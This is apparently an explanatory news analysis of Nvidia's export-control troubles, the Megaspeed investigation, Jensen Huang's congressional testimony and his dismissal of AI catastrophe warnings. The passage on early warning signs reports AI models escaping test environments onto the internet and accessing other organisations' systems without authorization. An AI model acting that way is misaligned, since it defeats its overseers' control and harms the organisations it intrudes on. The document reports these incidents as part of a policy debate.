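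BIS has long treated renting out computing power as a service, not an export, which left it with little direct authority over rentals. The new rule instead controls the chips that the data centre needs, closing a gap that location verification could not. The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to rented computing power entirely.

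Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a US server company with a Malaysian hub, told Martin that the rule added another layer of compliance for honest customers who had already passed background checks. He supported more safeguards but worried about "vilifying an entire region".

### Megaspeed

The case that brought Huang before Congress concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that split off from the Chinese games company 7Road in 2023. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia technology and that US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies evade export controls.

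*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) dates the investigation to 2024 and summarizes a joint statement that the Commerce and Justice departments issued on November 17, 2026. Investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, US and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company.

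The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation into possible export-control violations involving Megaspeed, according to *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026). On November 23, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List. American firms now need a licence to sell them anything covered by the export regulations, and BIS will presume that it should refuse. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the legal ground as a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. BIS did not find that diversion had occurred. Megaspeed says it conducted "lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). *Megaspeed on US blacklist*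 (Liang, 2026) reports that Singapore is also still investigating.

Huang had an undisclosed relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to him. US officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang says he does not share that suspicion, and China calls it groundless.

Nvidia says in its defence that it acted before the government did. A spokesperson told the Financial Times that the company had blocked Megaspeed voluntarily, without a blacklisting or an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Gioino (2026) points out in *'Troubling and potentially telling'* that this defence is stronger if Washington suspected Megaspeed from 2024 and never formally told Nvidia to stop. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Commerce Secretary Lutnick for not blacklisting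 the company sooner.

Huang told the Senate that Nvidia stopped the sales after inspecting Megaspeed's data centres and getting the impression that its staff "did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Yet four months after the block, Nvidia publicly said it had found no reason to believe that Megaspeed's chips had been diverted. The company may have meant only that it had no proof, but it did not tell the public about the boxes. Huang said at the hearing that Nvidia was still investigating firms linked to Megaspeed, including some it had learned about from recent news reports.

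### The change at the top of Nvidia

Nvidia's board announced on Sunday, November 8, that it would investigate Huang's relationship with the former Megaspeed executive. Huang, who had run the company since 1993, resigned as chief executive and board member on November 12. Nvidia put Kress in charge for the interim and named Jones, a former head of the chip-design software company Synopsys, as the board's first chair. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*, reports that the board planned to consider candidates from inside and outside the company.

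On November 17 the board set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee. It reinstated Huang on November 23, after Trump intervened. BIS published the Megaspeed listing hours later, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

Nvidia announced its wider compliance programme on November 30, the day before Huang faced House investigators. Non-US neoclouds, newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, will have to use Fleet Intelligence. A new chief compliance officer will report to both Huang and the board, and a vice president for global intelligence will lead a national security team. Nvidia also promised to apply the remote access rule worldwide and backed a law to give the rule a firmer legal basis. The House had passed such a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026.

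Each of these is a concession. In 2025 Nvidia said it could not track its chips, but it now requires some customers to track them. The company also expressed "confidence in Congress" to decide, with the administration, which chips may go to countries of concern and in what quantities. It had spent the previous year lobbying against bills that would have done this. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the programme as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

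Fleet Intelligence is consistent with Nvidia's opposition to remote disabling, because it reads data from chips but cannot switch them off. The tracking requirement is narrow. It covers companies like Megaspeed, but Huang told senators that diversion was happening further down the supply chain, after Nvidia had sold chips to computer manufacturers. A shell company that buys servers from one of these manufacturers and does not call itself a cloud provider could escape the requirement. The Chip Security Act would be broader because its requirement would apply to the chip itself, whoever buys it.

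### Two statements to Congress

Huang gave a written statement to two House committees on December 1 and a revised one to the Senate Banking Committee two days later. Hanson compared the two statements. The Senate version is public as *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026).

| Subject | House, December 1 | Senate, December 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | It "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge" | "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China"; recent reports raise more questions |
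| Nvidia's past compliance | He believes it has complied with all export control and national security laws | No such assurance; its responsibility is "to comply fully" |
| Sales to diverters | He believes Nvidia sold no restricted chips to customers it believed were diverting them to China | The same |
| Preventing smuggling | No admission that Nvidia cannot do it alone | "No company alone can stop smuggling" |
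| China policy | Restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market | No mention of Huawei; he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics" |
| Sensitive information | He does not believe he ever gave Alice Huang any | He "never" gave her any |
| New safeguards | A brief reference to steps announced the day before | Details of the new roles, the board committee and Fleet Intelligence |

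The change in Huang's account of Megaspeed matters most. On Tuesday he made a qualified claim about what the company had done. By Thursday he was describing only what he had believed, and that description could remain true even if investigators prove diversion. He may have become more careful after nearly 12 hours of questions. In the hearing, however, he partly returned to his earlier claim. When Warren accused him of lying about diversion, he answered, "It was not a lie," and said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips.

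The sentence that Huang kept in both versions also depends on belief, in this case Nvidia's. This matters legally because many export violations depend on what the seller knew. The US regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and they allow officials to infer that awareness when someone deliberately avoided the facts. Mast and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, accused Huang of "willful blindness" when they released the interview transcript on December 4. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) shows that they were criticizing his attitude to national security, not bringing a legal charge.

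*Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican summary, lists things Huang did not know or recall about Megaspeed, including how many chips Nvidia had sold it, what checks Nvidia had made and why the sales stopped. Two days later, he gave the Senate a reason for stopping them. He also told the House committees that he was unaware of the Chinese military using Nvidia chips, which Reuters had reported in 2024.

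His denial about sensitive information became firmer after the House interview, although lawmakers said he had acknowledged leaving phones and computers with Alice Huang. He told them he had no indication that anyone had taken anything from the devices.

Huang repeatedly said that Teter, the general counsel, was responsible for export compliance, customer checks and dealings with the government. The committees questioned Teter on December 2. Mast said afterwards that the two men's accounts did not match and that he "certainly" believed Teter more.

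Huang no longer disputes that smuggling occurs. He told Scott, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* compares this week's testimony with the certainty he had expressed for years.

### What investigators still want to know

A Justice Department official told Newsweek on December 3 that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The official was not under oath and the Megaspeed investigation is still open, so the remark does not clear the company. Trump wrote the same day that the investigation should be "strong, tough, and concise" and that Huang should be allowed to carry on if it found nothing important, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

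Members of Congress are seeking records and answers from both Nvidia and the administration. Scott has demanded that Nvidia preserve its records, and Republican Senator Pete Ricketts wants to subpoena board members about what they knew before Huang left and when they brought him back. Scott also ordered the Commerce Department to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro, and asked for a list of every "is informed" letter BIS has sent since January 2025. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants to know why the administration did not share its concerns about Megaspeed with Nvidia. Lutnick is due to appear before the Senate committee on December 17, and the committee has authorized a subpoena in case he does not come voluntarily.

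## Huang's rejection of AI doom

Huang's case for selling chips widely would be harder to make if AI were likely to cause a catastrophe. He says it isn't, and he criticizes people who warn that it might, dismissively calling them "doomers". He often makes four claims together, though someone could accept any one and reject the rest: AI will not wipe out humanity, frightening talk about AI does harm, companies that ask for regulation want an advantage, and AI will create more jobs than it destroys.

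Huang has differed from other technology leaders on AI doom for years. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Huang was a "notable absentee", according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*.

### The dispute with Dario Amodei

Huang's most frequent opponent is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. In May 2025, Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Reporters asked Huang about the prediction in Paris that June, and he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Huang's summary of Amodei's view: "AI is so scary that only they should do it."

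Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this. In a statement to Fortune and Tom's Hardware (*Anthropic fires back at Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*), the company pointed out that he had called for a national transparency standard for AI developers, including Anthropic. That is hard to reconcile with Huang's version, since a company that wanted to be the only developer would have little use for a disclosure rule covering all developers. In July 2025 Amodei called Huang's claim an outrageous lie on the Big Technology podcast. Nvidia responded by criticizing lobbying for "regulatory capture", which means shaping rules to serve the firms they are meant to restrain.

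Nvidia nevertheless supplies Anthropic with chips, and in November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in the company.

Huang shares much of Amodei's forecast of what AI will be able to do but rejects his view of the danger. Both expect AI that is smarter than humans soon and think it will radically change how people work, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Jensen vs. Dario*, published in July 2025. Huang said in March 2024 that AI could pass any test designed for humans within five years. He later told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI would generate 90% of the world's knowledge within a few years, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang tells Joe Rogan*. In the same conversation, he said that an AI doomsday was never going to happen.

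### Whether AI could end humanity

In July 2026 Huang told Axios that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense". He urged policymakers to consult more than "one or two" chief executives and not to restrict AI over scenarios that had not happened. In September he told CBS News that there was a 0% chance of AI ending the world by 2030.

*젠슨 황, 트럼프와 공개 통화⋯"AI 늦추는 전략은 잘못* (황, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24, gives the fullest account of the reasoning Huang presented at a conference in Los Angeles on September 14. Huang said there was too little science behind the percentages people give for the risk of extinction. He also pointed to earlier forecasts that AI would quickly replace radiologists, which proved wrong, as hospitals still need them. The best-known came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training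 radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years.

Huang is right that nobody has a tested method for calculating the chance of human extinction, but the same objection applies to his own figure of zero. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, notes that the AI companies do not use that number and instead publish risk estimates and capability thresholds, which are tools for working under uncertainty. Hinton's mistake is a reason to distrust predictions that confidently give a date, but it is little evidence about whether people could control an AI more capable than themselves.

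The absence of a catastrophe so far does not refute a forecast about systems that nobody has built yet. It would count against the forecast if the predicted date had passed or the predicted early signs had failed to appear. Some early signs have appeared. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own. These incidents are very far from extinction, but they are failures of control, which is what the warnings are about.

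Huang answers that such failures show a company losing control of its engineering, not that AI is uncontrollable. He argues that research labs are turning into organizations that run huge products, and that they can fix their problems by finding the causes, improving their processes and monitoring more closely. He similarly regards recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, as an ordinary gain in productivity, because companies test each model before they release it.

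This is his best argument, and it may turn out to be right. It depends on companies fixing problems before the models can do serious damage. The incidents that Anthropic reported also began in test environments, where Huang expects companies to catch problems.

### The cost of frightening people

Huang's second claim is that the warnings themselves do harm. On the No Priors podcast in January 2026, he said that "very well-respected people" had done a lot of damage by painting a "doomer narrative". He explained that "we're scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer", according to Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI*. In spring 2026 he worried that students would avoid software engineering just as the country needed more engineers, and in July he said that scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger.

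There is little sign that fear has held back investment. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026, while the warnings grew louder. Nvidia's shares did fall 3.4% on September 14 after Amodei called for slower development, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). But investors were worried about lower spending on AI in general, and Huang's claim was about spending that makes AI safer. Gizmodo objects that he never explained how putting more money into AI infrastructure would make AI safer. His worry about students is more plausible, because they can't easily undo their choice of degree.

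Even if fear is harmful, that is a reason to word warnings carefully and has no bearing on whether they are true. Huang seemed to accept this in March 2026, when asked how Anthropic could have better handled its contract dispute with the Pentagon. "Warning is good, scaring is less good," he replied, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026). In January he had also called it "too simplistic" to dismiss either side entirely, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI doomerism has 'done a lot of damage'*.

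He was harsher by spring. In *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*, Ma (2026) reports that he thought people who warned of an apocalypse were trying to be helpful and that guard rails mattered. But he called their predictions "ridiculous" and said they came from chief executives who believed they knew everything. By July he was calling the predictions "complete nonsense".

### Who gains from the warnings

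Huang also questions his opponents' motives. In January he asked why they were urging governments to create regulations that would "suffocate startups", and in July he told Axios that some companies hoped for "regulations to their advantage". He named nobody, though Anthropic and OpenAI had both pressed Washington to take the risks of advanced AI seriously.

Gizmodo, which otherwise mocks Huang, concedes that regulatory capture is a real risk and that companies talk about enormous dangers to advertise their products' power. Whether a rule would suffocate start-ups depends on how legislators write it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires AI developers to publish safety plans. The law's main requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it largely spares start-ups.

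A motive for making a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't show that it is false. Some of the warnings fit Huang's explanation badly. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is weak evidence of sincerity, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but it is an odd way to attract investors. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Huang praised Coxon's "great courage" a few days later.

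The same test applies to Huang. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* points out that he can sell more chips as AI grows and faces fewer restrictions. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was "talking his own book" but was also a genuine techno-optimist. Amodei may be just as sincere. Both men have billions of dollars at stake, and Huang's interest in fast, lightly regulated growth is at least as direct as Amodei's interest in rules.

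At a Goldman Sachs conference on September 10, 2026, Huang said people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. Security companies profit from alarm, but they did not invent this problem. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

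Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in its products in October, more than in any full year before 2026, and attributed the volume to language models. Unlike VulnCheck, which has something to sell, Microsoft had no commercial reason to exaggerate the flaws.

The figures give Huang some support, because attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws and that share has not risen. But the total number of recorded flaws has doubled, so attackers exploit about twice as many, roughly 1,400 compared with fewer than 700.

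### Jobs

Huang has explained his view of jobs more carefully than his view of extinction. In July 2025 he told Axios that Amodei would be "absolutely correct" if people had no new ideas and humanity would never need more than the work already being done, because higher productivity would then mean fewer workers. He argued that the opposite has happened historically, since people who can do more find more to do. He said some people would lose their jobs, but there would be more jobs overall.

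In spring 2026 Huang added a distinction between a job's task and its purpose. A software engineer's task is to write code, and the purpose is to solve problems and find new needs. If AI writes the code, the engineer can solve more problems, and Huang thinks the world needs far more software than it has. He estimated that AI had created more than half a million jobs. Ma notes that data from the hiring site Indeed showed growing demand for software engineers.

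The argument has a gap, because more demand for software increases demand for engineers only if people are still needed for part of the work. Farm machinery left plenty of work that machines could not do. But Huang expects AI to be smarter than humans and produce most of the world's knowledge, and such a system might handle both the task and the purpose of the job. He would need to explain why employers would still hire people.

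The evidence from 2026 is mixed, and it suggests that young workers are faring differently from everyone else. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

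Huang has been right so far that AI would not cause mass unemployment. But Amodei's prediction was about entry-level jobs, and the American and French findings suggest problems there, though far smaller than the loss of half of those jobs he warned of. His prediction covers five years, until 2030. Both men could be partly right, because an economy can gain jobs overall while offering fewer to people starting their careers.

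### Openness and engineering

Huang argues that companies should make AI safe by developing it in the open. "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me ..." he said in Paris in June 2025. Openness could mean telling the public how a company tests its models, which Anthropic also supports, or publishing the models themselves. Outside researchers can find faults in a published model, but anyone can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. Huang favours open models that companies and countries can use to build their own AI. Nvidia publishes some itself, and it sells chips, which everyone who runs a model needs.

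He also believes further engineering makes AI safer. At a Korea Society gala in New York on September 28, 2026, he said that ChatGPT had become more reliable because the technology had advanced, and compared this to cars, which gained automatic emergency braking as their engines improved. The Korea Daily's *Jensen Huang — AI Safety and Development Must Accelerate Together* (2026) reports that he wanted AI to have outside auditors and review boards like those in aviation and the car industry.

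The comparison is an argument for more regulation than Huang usually supports. American carmakers must meet federal safety standards, and an airliner needs government certification before it can carry passengers. The comparison also fits some risks better than others. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes for its users, but it can also be better at breaking into computers. Engineers learned to build safer cars by studying crashes, but they could not learn that way from a disaster that nobody survived.

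### The calls to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay proposing that AI companies slow down, which Altman and Elon Musk later endorsed. Huang responded two days later at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, saying the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety. When President Trump phoned him on stage and called the whole thing a hoax, Huang told him "you saw through all of that" but did not repeat the word "hoax", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying*.

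He was more measured in the rest of the session, advising any AI developer that felt it was "out of control" to pause or pace itself (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*). Yet on September 18 he called on the industry to develop AI as fast as it could (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*). He added that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*).

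Dina treats this as a reversal, but the headline wrongly dates the earlier remark to August. The two statements are compatible if Huang thinks each company should set its own pace. He expressed that view at the Korea Society gala, where he said people could choose to slow themselves down but should not impose that on others.

That does not address the main reason for companies to slow down together, which is that a company that slows down alone falls behind while its rivals build the systems it was worried about. Huang's stronger objection is that China would keep going, which is a serious problem for any slowdown limited to American companies. But if Chinese progress is a reason for the United States to hurry, it is also a reason to hesitate before selling China the chips that would speed up that progress.

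### What Nvidia promised under the White House accord

The day after the gala, Huang signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. The other signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. Mascellino describes the controls that the accord expects of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that models do not hack into systems.
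- An internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the board to oversee all of this.

The White House added deadlines after meeting the companies on December 3. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire its auditor by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim to" have their board committees review compliance by then.

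These promises cover a small part of Nvidia's business, the models it trains. Nothing in the four layers limits its chip sales or requires it to check what its customers build. The export-control committee that Nvidia's board set up in November does not oversee model safety, so the company still needs board oversight in that area.

Huang and Amodei both signed the accord. Huang said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned", while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", as Basu reports. The accord is voluntary, though it leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.
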